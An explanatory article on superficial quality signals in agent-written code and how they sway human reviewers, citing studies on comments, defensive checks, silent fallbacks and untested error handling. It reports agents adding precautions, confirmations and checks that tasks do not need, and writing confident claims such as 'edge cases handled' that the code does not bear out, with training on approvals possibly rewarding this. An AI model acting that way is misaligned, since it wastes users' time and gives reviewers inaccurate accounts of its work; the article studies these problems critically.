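# Superficial quality signals in AI-written code and reviewer approval

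## What are superficial quality signals in code, and why do reviewers rely on them?

When programmers share a piece of software, a change usually goes in only after someone other than its writer has read and approved it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little human help, now write many of the changes that people review this way. Their code often comes with apparent signs of care, such as a comment on every line, checks for bad input, passing tests and a confident summary. Some of these are useful, but others are superficial quality signals, which are traits that make code look careful even though a programmer could delete them without losing correct behaviour, the ability to detect faults, or information that anyone needs.

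### From pull request to merge

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and a history of every change to them. To change the code, an author works on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version untouched, and then opens a pull request, which proposes bringing the branch's edits into the main version. According to *About pull requests*, from the widely used code-hosting site GitHub, the request brings together the author's description, the results of automated checks such as tests, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed.

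After reading the diff, a reviewer can comment, request changes or approve, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Approval signals that the change is ready to merge into the main version. A project can require approval before merging, and under the rules in GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors cannot approve their own pull requests.

At Google, where nearly every change is reviewed, reviewers approve code by marking it "LGTM", for "looks good to me". They are vouching that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it, though they have not proved either. According to Google's own account, the primary goal of a review is to get another engineer to consent to the change, and review is one of several layers of defence, useful but imperfect.

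The reviewer may be a person or an AI system, and often both take part. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at one large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those surveyed, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI to help with their own reviews. People still tend to hold the formal authority to approve code. For example, GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, can post an approval, but that approval does not count towards the number a project requires.

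In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) traced public GitHub projects over time and found that more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the rate for human-written pull requests. So for now, most agent-written code in those projects needs human approval before it is merged.

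### Why reviewers go by visible signs

To be certain about a change, a reviewer would work out independently what the code should do, trace every path through it, find everything that calls it, and run it on edge cases. That can take as long as writing the change.

Reviewers are often short of time. In Newman and colleagues' survey, the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. At least half the time, 41% of respondents felt pressure to review faster, and 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. For each problem, far more respondents said it had got worse since AI-assisted writing arrived than said it had improved. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

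Repository data also suggest that reviewers are not keeping pace with the amount of code submitted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the AI-related GitHub projects of 224 organisations. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the starting rate on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Comment counts are a crude measure of attention, because a tool may have caught the trivial problems before a person looked, and wordier code lowers the rate by itself.

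Reviewers who are short of time judge code partly by signs of its quality. When a person wrote the code, many of these signs concern the author. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries what shapes their initial trust in a change. For human-written changes, 77.9% picked the author's track record and 72.5% picked the author's familiarity with that part of the system. These shortcuts are sensible, because someone who has written sound code for the payments module for six years will probably continue to do so.

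An agent's pull request weakens such shortcuts because reviewers can tell little from the name on it about how much anyone checked, so they are left with what they can see on the screen. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees now felt obliged to read every pull request as if an intern had written it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a companion paper from the same survey, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note that reviewers rarely know how each line was produced, so they infer authorship and accountability from descriptions, tests, commit history, the contributor's replies and any evidence that a person adapted the code by hand.

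Several of these signs have become less informative because AI agents can produce them with little effort. Rahman and colleagues draw here on signalling theory, which studies how observable cues convey qualities that are otherwise hard to check. Such a cue is informative as long as it is easier to produce for those who have the quality than for those who lack it. A person who writes a test for a strange input has usually had to think about that input, so the test is fair evidence of the thinking. An agent can write the test, a comment above it and a paragraph of explanation in seconds, whether or not the code handles the input.

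In the *Plausible Is Not Enough* survey, 64.9% of reviewers said they start with less trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones. When asked what most often satisfies them that they have checked enough to approve, 41.0% named tests covering the risky behaviour for human-written changes, but only 23.8% did for AI-written ones. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said they need to reason through the critical cases themselves. These are self-reports, and reviewers may act differently when they are busy. Agarwal and colleagues, drawing on blog posts and forum threads, propose that reviewers examine polished code less thoroughly, but they leave this claim for others to test.

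### The removal criterion

A trait of code is superficial if removing it leaves the program correct in every case where it was correct before, leaves its tests able to catch the same faults, and takes nothing useful from the reader. Otherwise, the trait reflects real care, meaning work that prevents, detects or explains a failure that could occur.

All three parts of the criterion are necessary. Comments never affect what a program does, so a criterion based only on behaviour would count every comment as superficial, even one that warns the next programmer about a trap. Tests don't change the program's behaviour either, but they are valuable for the faults they would expose.

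Whether a line of code is useful also depends on the code around it. A check for a missing value, which Python represents as `None`, may prevent a crash every day in a function that reads files uploaded by strangers, but the same check does nothing in a function whose callers always supply a complete list. To tell which case applies, the reviewer has to read the callers, and reviewers tend to skip that kind of work when time is short.

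Four traits of agent-written code are the main candidates for superficial quality signals. Some comments restate the code beside them, which adds nothing for a reader who can follow the code. Redundant defensive checks guard against conditions that types, callers or other code already rule out. They often come with a silent fallback, which is error handling that hides a failure from the caller by returning a default value. Some tests cannot fail, either because the assertion holds whatever the code does or because the test never covers the case where the code is wrong. Finally, some text claims to have dealt with the objections reviewers usually raise, using phrases such as "edge cases handled", when no work was done to address them. In *Anti-patterns*, the programmer Simon Willison warns that agents write convincing-looking pull request descriptions, and tells submitters to check the description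 as well as the code.

### One bug, written twice

Suppose a shop wants the total value of each month's orders. The function below takes a list of orders and two dates, and returns the total value of the orders that fall between those dates.

```python
def month_total(orders, start, end):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if start <= order.date < end:
            total += order.amount
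    return total
```

The rest of the program calls the function with the first and last days of the month, so for March `end` is 31 March. The condition `order.date < end` includes only dates before `end`, so the total omits every order placed on the 31st. With orders of 40 on 10 March, 60 on 20 March and 25 on 31 March, the function returns 100 instead of 125.

Here is the same function as a more industrious-looking author might submit it.

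```python
def month_total(orders, start, end):
    # Check that orders is not None
    if orders is None:
        return 0
    try:
        # Start the total at zero
        total = 0
        # Loop over the orders
        for order in orders:
            # Check that the date is between start and end
            if start <= order.date < end:
                # Add the amount to the total
                total += order.amount
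        # Return the total
        return total
    except Exception:
        # Return 0 if an error occurs
        return 0
```

A test comes with it. The test uses a mock, a stand-in for a real component, in place of the shop's order store.

```python
def test_month_total():
    store = Mock()
    store.all_orders.return_value = [
        Order(date=date(2026, 3, 10), amount=40),
        Order(date=date(2026, 3, 20), amount=60),
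    ]
    total = month_total(store.all_orders(),
                        date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 3, 31))
    assert total == 100
```

The pull request description reads: "Adds monthly order totals. Handles edge cases, including missing data and errors. Covered by tests."

The padded function is three times as long as the plain one and has the same bug. It still returns 100 for the three March orders.

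Removing the comments loses no information and may even help the reader slightly, because the phrase "between start and end" leaves unclear the only detail that matters, whether `end` itself counts. The `None` check can also be removed without changing the result, since every caller passes a list and the branch never runs.

The `try`/`except` block makes the code worse. If a faulty import left one order's amount as text instead of a number, the plain version would stop with an error when it tried to add that amount, and somebody would find the bad record. The padded version returns 0, which looks the same as a month without sales.

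The test is a less clear-cut case. It would fail if someone deleted the line that does the adding, so it detects some faults and is not tautological in the strict sense of passing whatever the code does. But both of its orders are dated mid-month, so it passes whether the function uses the buggy `<` or the correct `<=`. Adding an order dated 31 March, and raising the expected total to match, would have exposed the bug. That would take about one line of code, and it would be evidence of genuine care.

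The description's claim about edge cases is false for the one edge case that matters, so the reviewer would be better informed without it.

In the plain version, a hurried reviewer has only one condition to think about, and the lack of a test prompts them to ask what happens on the last day of the month. In the padded version, the same condition is on the eleventh of eighteen lines, under a comment that seems to explain it, and the obvious questions about tests and edge cases already have answers.

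### Approval as a training signal, and the word "bait"

Companies that build coding agents also learn from what reviewers and users accept. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. One stated aim was code that mirrors "human style and PR preferences". *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model's work into rewards for further training. If users accept a padded function as readily as a sound one, this training can reward padding.

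A trait works as bait when it wins a reviewer's approval without making the code better. The word describes the effect on the reviewer and does not imply that the agent or anyone else put the trait there for that purpose. The needless `None` check would have the same effect on a tired reviewer whether the model picked up the habit from tutorials, an instruction to be thorough, or training on approvals. Not every superficial signal works as bait. A reviewer who is tired of comments that explain obvious code may reject the padded version and approve the plain one, despite its bug.

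## When is a code comment useful, and when does it only look careful?

Of all the signs of care an agent can add, comments are the cheapest, because nothing breaks when a comment is useless or false.

### Restatements, reasons and claims

Some comments restate the code, like this one from the padded shop function:

```python
total += order.amount  # Add the amount to the total
```

Others give a reason or a constraint that the code cannot show:

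```python
time.sleep(2)  # The bank rejects requests less than two seconds apart
```

A comment can also make a claim about how the code behaves:

```python
def next_invoice_number():  # Thread-safe
```

Unlike the comment about the total, the one about the bank is risky to delete. Without it, the next person to tidy the file will think the two-second pause is pointless and remove it, and payments will start to fail.

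The invoice comment is harder to judge. "Thread-safe" means that several parts of a program can call the function at once without getting wrong results. If that is true, the comment is useful because programmers can call the function without reading its code. But if the function reads the last number, adds one and saves the result with nothing to stop two calls from overlapping, two customers can get the same invoice number, and the comment gives the reviewer a reason not to look for the fault. The same applies to "handles all cases", and agents also put such claims in pull request descriptions. The wording is the same whether or not the claim is true, so a reviewer has to check the code. That is easier when the comment includes the condition the claim depends on, as in `# Thread-safe: callers hold invoice_lock`.

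A comment can restate what a line of code does or explain why it is written that way. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows several versions of a short program that finds two numbers in a list adding up to a target. In the version prompted for comments on what the code does, one line has the comment "record value with its index". In the version prompted for comments on why, the same line has "store after lookup to avoid using the same index twice". Only the second comment would stop a later programmer from moving the line above the lookup and introducing a bug.

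### How heavily AI-written code is commented

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison with human code in real projects, in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for comments that credit an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT", and worked out which code each comment covered. They matched 7,471 of the AI-written files with human-written files of similar size from the same projects, dating from before the first known AI-assisted change. The AI-written files had a higher ratio of comments, although the number of comment lines per file did not differ significantly. The search method probably inflates the ratio for AI-written files, because it could only find files with at least one comment.

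AI models differ widely in how much they comment their code. Pan and colleagues had 88 models solve competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench and measured the share of each model's output tokens (word fragments) that fell inside comments. The share ranged from 0.1% for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B to 71.4% for one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comments made up more than 20% of the output for nearly half the models and less than 2% for a tenth of them. Models from the same company also varied, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini at 0.6% and its GPT-5.4-Nano at 39.4%. These figures have no human baseline, and they come from short puzzles rather than changes to a shared project.

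Comment density doesn't measure how many comments are superficial. For 13 of the models, Pan and colleagues had a language model sort each comment line by whether it explained a choice or described the code. The table shows six of these models. Lines that fit neither category were mostly headings and decoration.

| Model | Output tokens in comments | Comment lines giving a reason | Comment lines describing the code |
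|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (Google) | 39.5% | 35.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano (OpenAI) | 39.4% | 40.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (Alibaba) | 27.5% | 12.5% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 22.6% | 29.8% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 15.7% | 12.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick (Meta) | 11.3% | 7.4% | 62.6% |

The last column includes comments that name an algorithm or explain a subtle mechanism, which can save a reader a good deal of work, so it is not the share of comments that restate the code. The label closest to restatement is for comments that describe a particular step in procedural terms. Across the 13 models, it applied to between 3.9% and 39.2% of comment lines. But when a person labelled 100 snippets by hand, the language model agreed with that person on this label barely more often than chance. Agreement was good on which comments give reasons, so the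 more reliable finding is that these made up between 3.5% and 40.7% of comment lines, depending on the model.

In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a rougher estimate for agents working on real bugs. They took agents' successful fixes to open-source Python projects, kept those that were longer than the human fix, and asked two language models to explain the extra length. The models flagged excessive documentation in around 20–30% of these longer fixes. That category includes added function descriptions and notes about what had changed, as well as comments on obvious code. Because the prompt told the models to treat the human fix as optimal, a helpful comment could count as excess if it was missing from the human fix.

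By contrast, *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports that missing comments account for 88.97% of the documentation faults that automated rules found in AI-written code. However, even a useless comment satisfies a rule that requires one. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) reports that people and older models both comment frequently when they solve problems from the APPS benchmark. In the *MultiAIGCD* (2025) dataset, the median human-written sample has one comment line. Most AI-written samples have none because the researchers told the models to leave comments out.

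Human commenting practice is also an unreliable baseline. *Are your comments outdated?* (2024) cites a study in which 77% of more than 33,000 methods (functions that belong to a larger unit of code) had no comment at the top. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) used automatic detectors to look for AI-written comments in eight projects. Most of the comments flagged were explanations or metadata, but the researchers had no confirmed examples to check the detectors against, and the label "explanation" doesn't show how many comments merely repeat the code.

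### What comments do for human readers

In controlled experiments, comments have mostly helped programmers understand code. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reviews several of these experiments. Takang and colleagues found that comments improved comprehension whatever naming convention the code used. Nurvitadhi and colleagues found a benefit from comments on individual Java methods but none from comments on whole classes. In Kolodziej's experiment, programmers understood commented code faster and answered more questions about it correctly.

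A comment can be useful even if it says what the code does rather than why. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) found that programmers understood code better when labels named the algorithms in it than a control group did with the same code unlabeled. A name like "binary search" can save the reader from having to decode twenty lines.

For superficial comments, the most relevant result in that review is Börstler and Paech's finding that even poor comments made readers feel they understood the code better. If comments can create that feeling without improving understanding, a reviewer may become more confident about a function just because it is padded with them.

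Li and colleagues then tested whether comments change what programmers do. They asked 173 programmers to attempt a JavaScript problem, showed them an AI-written solution with or without comments, and let them revise their own code. Participants shown the commented version submitted code that more closely resembled the AI's. The effect did not vary detectably with expertise, though the median participant had only three years of programming experience. Borrowing code also differs from approving it in a review. The experiment doesn't show whether participants understood the commented solution better or trusted it more, and the same problem arises when language models grade code.

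Researchers have done less of this kind of testing on readers with comments that are wrong rather than poor. Much of the work looks at project histories instead. *Are your comments outdated?* describes how notes about pending work become outdated when someone finishes the work but forgets to delete the note, and warns that old documentation can mislead people who call a method. Developers do fix such mismatches. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) cites researchers who read 500 commits (saved sets of changes) to classify the inconsistencies that developers had fixed.

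AI-written comments can be wrong from the start. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) catalogues errors in comments written by GPT-3, a model long since superseded. One comment implied that a method supported every option on a list, while the human-written comment limited it to some of them. A programmer who believed this "handles all cases" claim could pass in an unsupported option.

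### The case for heavy commenting

The best argument for letting agents comment freely is that comments may help the model itself, apart from any benefit to human readers. A language model writes its output in order, and what it has already written becomes context for what comes next. A comment above a function can therefore serve as a plan, and a model that has to skip the comment may write worse code.

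Pan and colleagues forbade comments to test whether models use them to work through a problem. Four of the 14 models then solved significantly fewer LiveCodeBench problems, with GPT-5.4-Nano falling from 59.6% to 46.1% and Google's small Gemma-4-E4B from 53.7% to 39.2%. The other ten showed no significant change. The models that dropped the most normally open with a long block of comments, which is consistent with that use. But the instruction also ruled out "any explanatory text", so the loss may not be due to comments alone. Models that reason at length before they answer can plan in that reasoning instead, which may be why some of the highest scorers hardly comment.

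Asking models for more comments had mixed effects. Asking for comments on what the code does significantly helped two models and hurt three, while asking for comments that give reasons helped four and hurt two.

To find out what makes a comment helpful, Pan and colleagues took opening comments written by stronger models and placed them at the start of four small models' answers, as if the small models had written them. When the comments described a correct solution, the small models' success rate rose by 17.2 percentage points on average. The researchers then had a language model make one central step in each set of comments wrong while keeping the length and confident tone. On the problems used for this test, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% unaided, 70.8% with correct comments, and 48.2% with the altered ones. Comments written for a different problem cut success by 20.8 points.

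The style of comments mattered far less than their content. Rewriting correct comments in a hesitant tone made no significant difference in the two models tested, but replacing specifics with generic descriptions and vague assurances lowered their scores by 7.0 and 5.3 points. A comment such as "handles edge cases efficiently" therefore does little to help either a model or a reviewer reason about the code.

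Even where comments help a model think, this is a weak reason to leave them all in the pull request. They are no longer needed for planning once the code exists, so an agent could write them freely and then delete any that won't help a later reader, who may be another agent. The small models in Pan and colleagues' experiment were in effect such readers, working from someone else's notes. Correct notes helped them, but subtly wrong ones wiped out the gain. Pan and colleagues also cite work in which comments giving reasons helped models fix bugs, and comments that did not match the code made models write worse tests.

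*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) adds evidence from the files of standing instructions that projects keep for their coding agents. The researchers had an agent prune files taken from real projects. When comments recorded the likely reason for each instruction, the agent cut more, yet the pruned files scored 44.2% on a test of whether later work respected the instructions, against 37.6% without comments. This was a single run on instructions rather than code, but code comments should help in the same way, because an agent that knows why a line is there can tell when it is safe to remove.

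Novices may also want more comments. Someone in their first month of Python may need a comment to learn that `+=` adds to a total. This is a fair reason to comment heavily in a tutorial, but a weak one in a payments system whose maintainers all know the language.

### What toolmakers tell their models

The companies that make coding agents have mostly told them to comment less. Willison quotes the June 2025 system prompt (the model's standing instructions) for Gemini CLI, in which Google tells the model to add comments "sparingly", to focus on why the code does something rather than what it does, and never to talk to the user through comments. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that rules out comments like "Assigns the value to the variable" and allows brief comments before complex blocks, but only rarely.

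Anthropic has relaxed its instructions on code comments in the prompt for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic once told the agent to "default to writing no comments" and limited any comment to one short line. It accepted that this advice would sometimes be wrong, since older models wrote many incorrect comments without it. Anthropic says newer models have better judgement, and it now tells them to match the comment density, naming and idiom of the surrounding code.

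These prompts suggest that the makers saw over-commenting as a habit worth correcting, at least in earlier models. A benchmark run without them may overstate how many comments users of these products see. Anthropic's new rule is for the agent to match the project's own commenting habits, which should work well where people have commented with care. In a project already full of comments that restate the code, an agent that follows the rule will probably add more.

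## How much defensive code do coding agents add without need?

Needless defensive code, unlike a needless comment, can change what a program does. For example, the padded version of `month_total` returned 0 instead of stopping with an error.

### Three forms of needless protection

The simplest form of unneeded defensive code is a check for an input that can't occur. Suppose a shop gives students 10% off and staff 25% off, and an agent writes this function to work out the price.

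```python
DISCOUNTS = {"student": 10, "staff": 25}

def discounted(price, percent):
    if percent < 0 or percent > 100:
        return price
    return price * (100 - percent) / 100

to_pay = discounted(price, DISCOUNTS[customer.group])
```

The last line is the only call to the function, so `percent` is always 10 or 25 and the program never reaches `return price`. To learn this, a reviewer has to find the call and then the table of discounts. A reviewer who doesn't check will probably assume that `percent` sometimes has unexpected values.

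The check could even do harm later. If someone mistypes the staff discount as 250, staff pay full price and no error appears. Without the check, the program would calculate a negative price, which is much easier to notice.

A broad exception handler with a silent fallback is more dangerous. Python raises an exception when something fails, which normally stops the program with a message about the cause. A handler catches the exception so the program can continue. Here the shop wants the average sales of its several branches.

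```python
def branch_sales(branch):
    try:
        return sum(order.amount for order in load_orders(branch))
    except Exception:
        return 0

average = sum(branch_sales(b) for b in branches) / len(branches)
```

Suppose three branches sold 900, 1,200 and 1,500, an average of 1,200. Then a disk fault damages the third branch's file. `load_orders` raises an exception, the handler catches it, and the function returns 0. The last line includes that 0 in the average, dividing 2,100 by three. The owner sees an average of 700 and thinks sales have fallen by 42%.

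This handler is called broad because `except Exception` catches almost every kind of error, including mistakes in the code itself. If the agent had misspelled `load_orders`, every branch would appear to have sold nothing.

Writing a warning to a log helps only if someone reads the log. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) gives the example of a function that returns the status "ok" even when it fails to save data. It logs a warning, but the rest of the program carries on as if the data had been saved.

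Agents also duplicate protection that exists elsewhere. This function makes up to three attempts to download a supplier's price list.

```python
def fetch_prices(client, url):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return client.get(url)
        except TimeoutError:
            continue
```

That is sensible unless `client` already tries each request three times, in which case the supplier's failing server receives nine requests. If each attempt takes ten seconds to time out, the user waits 90 seconds instead of 30. After the last failure, the loop ends and the function returns `None`, so the duplicate retry code also contains a silent fallback.

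### Where a guard is worth having

The range check in `discounted` would be useful if shop assistants typed in the percentage, because someone would eventually type 250. The check should then report the mistake instead of silently charging full price. In that case it would guard a system boundary, where data arrives from outside the project's control, such as from a form, an uploaded file or another company's service. Reading the project's own code cannot rule out bad data there.

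Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction for Claude to validate input only at system boundaries and omit error handling and fallbacks for scenarios that can't happen. Anthropic suggests it to reduce over-engineering by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The Codex prompt that OpenAI recommends focuses more on silent fallbacks. It prohibits broad handlers, "success-shaped fallbacks", and early returns on invalid input without logging or reporting it.

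Even a prompt that asks for defensive programming can make the same distinction. One in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tells the agent to try hostile inputs, but to place guards at the entry point and avoid redundant ones. It also tells the agent to retest valid inputs afterwards, because a check that rejects a valid input is a new bug. For instance, a rule that surnames may contain only letters would reject customers named O'Brien.

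Some checks deeper inside a program can be reasonable. Code often outlives its first callers, and a new caller may pass a value that was impossible before. But this only justifies a check that stops with a clear error. If the check returns a default instead, the new caller gets a wrong result and no warning.

### Measuring needless precautions

To count needless precautions, researchers first have to establish which ones a task needs. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact. One version includes a fact showing that a certain precaution is unnecessary, and the other omits or reverses that fact.

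The researchers began with records of 18,922 sessions in which developers used coding agents for ordinary work. Experts agreed on 5,574 stretches where an agent had guarded against a risk more than the evidence called for, and sorted these into 44 recurring situations. The researchers then used those situations to build 200 pairs of tasks in 50 open-source Python and Go projects. The fact that decides whether a safeguard is needed is always a statement about the situation, such as "this is the final version", never an instruction such as "do not add checks", so the agent has to work out what the fact implies for the code.

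In one pair, the agent has to replace an older way of counting the 1s in a binary number with Python's `int.bit_count()` method, which exists only in Python 3.10 and later. In the version with the deciding fact, the project requires Python 3.10 or later, so a two-line change is enough. In the other version, according to a note in the file, a separate tool still built for Python 3.8 uses a copy of the code. An agent worried about older versions might write this:

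```python
try:
    count = o.subboxBitmap.bit_count()
except AttributeError:
    count = bin(o.subboxBitmap).count("1")
```

The fallback makes sense for the tool that runs on Python 3.8. If everyone has Python 3.10 or later, nothing can trigger it, so it counts as a violation.

The violation rate is the share of runs with the deciding fact in which the agent took a precaution that the fact had made unnecessary. Evidence responsiveness measures how much the fact changed the agent's behaviour:

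*evidence responsiveness = 1 − (rate with the fact ÷ rate without the fact)*

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, took such precautions in 17.7% of runs with the fact, which is its violation rate, and in 51.3% of runs without it. Its evidence responsiveness is 1 − 17.7/51.3, or 65.5%. An agent that took the precaution equally often in both versions would score zero for responsiveness, even if it rarely took it. The runs without the fact serve only as a baseline, since the precaution may be reasonable there.

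The researchers used an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to determine whether each run contained a needless precaution. Its verdicts matched human experts' labels on 96.5% of 200 runs. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under test, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judge a subset of 3,200 runs again. For every model, the violation rates from the two judges were within 2.5 percentage points of each other.

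### Results for eight models

Luo and colleagues tested four Anthropic models in Claude Code and four OpenAI models in Codex. Each model attempted all 400 task versions three times, for 9,600 runs.

| Model | Tasks completed | Precaution taken without the fact | Precaution taken with the fact (violation rate) | Evidence responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 78.7% | 58.7% | 25.4% |
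| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.4% | 45.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 30.0% | 11.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.3% | 51.3% | 17.7% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.6% | 52.5% | 21.0% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5% | 42.7% | 18.2% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8% | 41.0% | 19.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 45.2% | 25.5% | 43.4% |

Across all models, agents took the precaution in 48.4% of runs without the fact and 24.2% of runs with it. Every model took significantly fewer precautions when the fact was present, but none stopped altogether. Only Claude Opus 5 was at the top of the range, and the other seven models had an average violation rate of about 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, largely because it took few precautions in either version.

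Models that completed more tasks tended to have higher violation rates (rank correlation 0.55), but with only eight models this could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Of the runs with violations, 92.7% still passed the check for task completion, so the check did little to detect them. Developers who looked at a sample of passing runs were less satisfied with those that contained needless precautions.

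The benchmark covers four reasons why a precaution may be unnecessary, and the agents responded to them very differently.

| What the fact establishes | Precaution taken without the fact | Precaution taken with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone or something else already deals with it | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| How much checking is enough | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

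Redundant checks and duplicate protection are mostly in the top two rows, where the fact made little difference. The drop from 21.8% to 20.9% was not statistically significant. Even Haiku 4.5, the most responsive model overall, guarded against impossible failures as often with the fact as without it.

This may depend more on where the facts were than on what they established. In the bottom two rows, the deciding fact was in the user's instruction, while in the top two it was mostly in the project's files, where an agent could more easily overlook it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. In ordinary work, though, a check is usually redundant because of callers, types and settings in the project's files, so the overall halving of precautions probably overstates how well agents leave out redundant code.

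### Precautions that leave no code behind

Luo and colleagues also count extra test runs, backups and requests for confirmation as violations, so a violation doesn't have to involve any code in the pull request. For example, asking the user to confirm that 0.16.1 is the final version number of a release is a violation if the instruction has already established this.

In another task, an agent can write the right code and still commit a violation. The agent has to repair a silent fallback in Dynaconf, a Python library for managing settings. Dynaconf's loader took any import error to mean that a settings module was missing and tried to load the file another way, which hid real errors inside the module. The right fix is to catch only the error for a missing module and add one test. In the version with the deciding fact, automated checks already run the project's full test suite on every pull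 request, so an agent that runs the full suite itself commits a violation.

The violation rate is therefore not the share of pull requests with redundant code. Even the 30.2% figure for failures that cannot happen includes some needless backups and file comparisons. Extra test runs waste time but add no code for a maintainer to deal with, and they can impress a reviewer only if the agent highlights them in its summary.

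Work by an overlapping team suggests that coding agents do much of their excess checking when the instruction doesn't say how much to do. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 48 tasks to four newer models: GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3. When the instruction specified how much checking to do, the models exceeded it in 2.6% to 21.4% of runs. When the instruction left this open, they did more than the researchers judged necessary in 64.0% to 97.9% of runs.

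In at least 89.3% of each model's excessive runs, the first excessive action left the project's files unchanged. Nearly all of these runs still succeeded, but they typically took 1.46 times as long as the same model's more restrained runs on the same task. The share is high partly because the researchers' automatic checker looked mainly for repeated tests and unrequested checks, and because the figure covers only the first excessive action in each run. An agent that ran a test twice and then added a pointless `None` check would count as having left the files unchanged.

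### Error handling in AI-written and human-written files

Parris compared agents with people, which neither of those experiments did. The study used a rule-based scanner to look for code likely to hide failures in 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same three languages. It found 0.435 high-severity problems per AI-attributed file and 0.242 per human-written one.

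Much of the difference came from exception handling, with 263 failures in the AI-attributed files and 185 in the others. Scattered fallbacks were about equally common in both groups (33 and 35), as were functions whose return value could mean either "nothing found" or "something failed" (30 and 32). AI-written code may therefore swallow more errors without being more defensive in every way.

These results need some caution. In an earlier comparison of 600 files, Parris found almost no difference in Python (0.11 and 0.12 high-severity problems per file), but in the larger comparison the rate for AI-attributed Python files was more than double the human rate. The scanner can't identify who wrote a particular handler or whether a fallback was deliberate. The files also weren't matched by type of software, and a web service may need more error handling than a calculation library.

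Mao and colleagues compared AI-written and human-written code on more than 50 code-level measures and found rather small differences. They suggest that developers are careful about how they use AI in real projects. Their data end in 2025 and come mostly from general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so the findings may not reflect what today's coding agents do with less supervision.

### Error handling that no test runs

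If an agent adds a guard to handle a real failure, one would hope to find a test for that failure. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of those that changed the program, only 49.6% also changed its tests.

The researchers then measured coverage, meaning which of the agents' added lines ran during the projects' tests, including any tests the agents wrote. They could do this for 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests, all merged. The table shows the share of added lines that no test ran. "Try-catch" is the study's label for lines in exception-handling blocks, and "throw" lines raise an error.

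| Kind of line | Java lines added | Java lines missed | Python lines added | Python lines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try-catch | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% |
| Throw | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% |
| Return | 367 | 39.8% | 2,189 | 71.4% |
| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% |
| If | 308 | 13.3% | 3,094 | 62.5% |

Among the common kinds of code, error handling was the least tested in both Python and Java. The gap was much larger in Java, but that figure is based on only 43 lines, and the Java projects were smaller than is typical of the full dataset. Error handling stands out less in Python because tests missed most code of every kind. The study has no human-written pull requests for comparison, and people may also leave error handling untested.

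The low miss rate for `if` lines in Java doesn't mean that tests triggered the guards. In `discounted`, `if percent < 0 or percent > 100` runs on every call, so it counts as covered even though the condition is always false. No test reaches the `return price` line beneath it.

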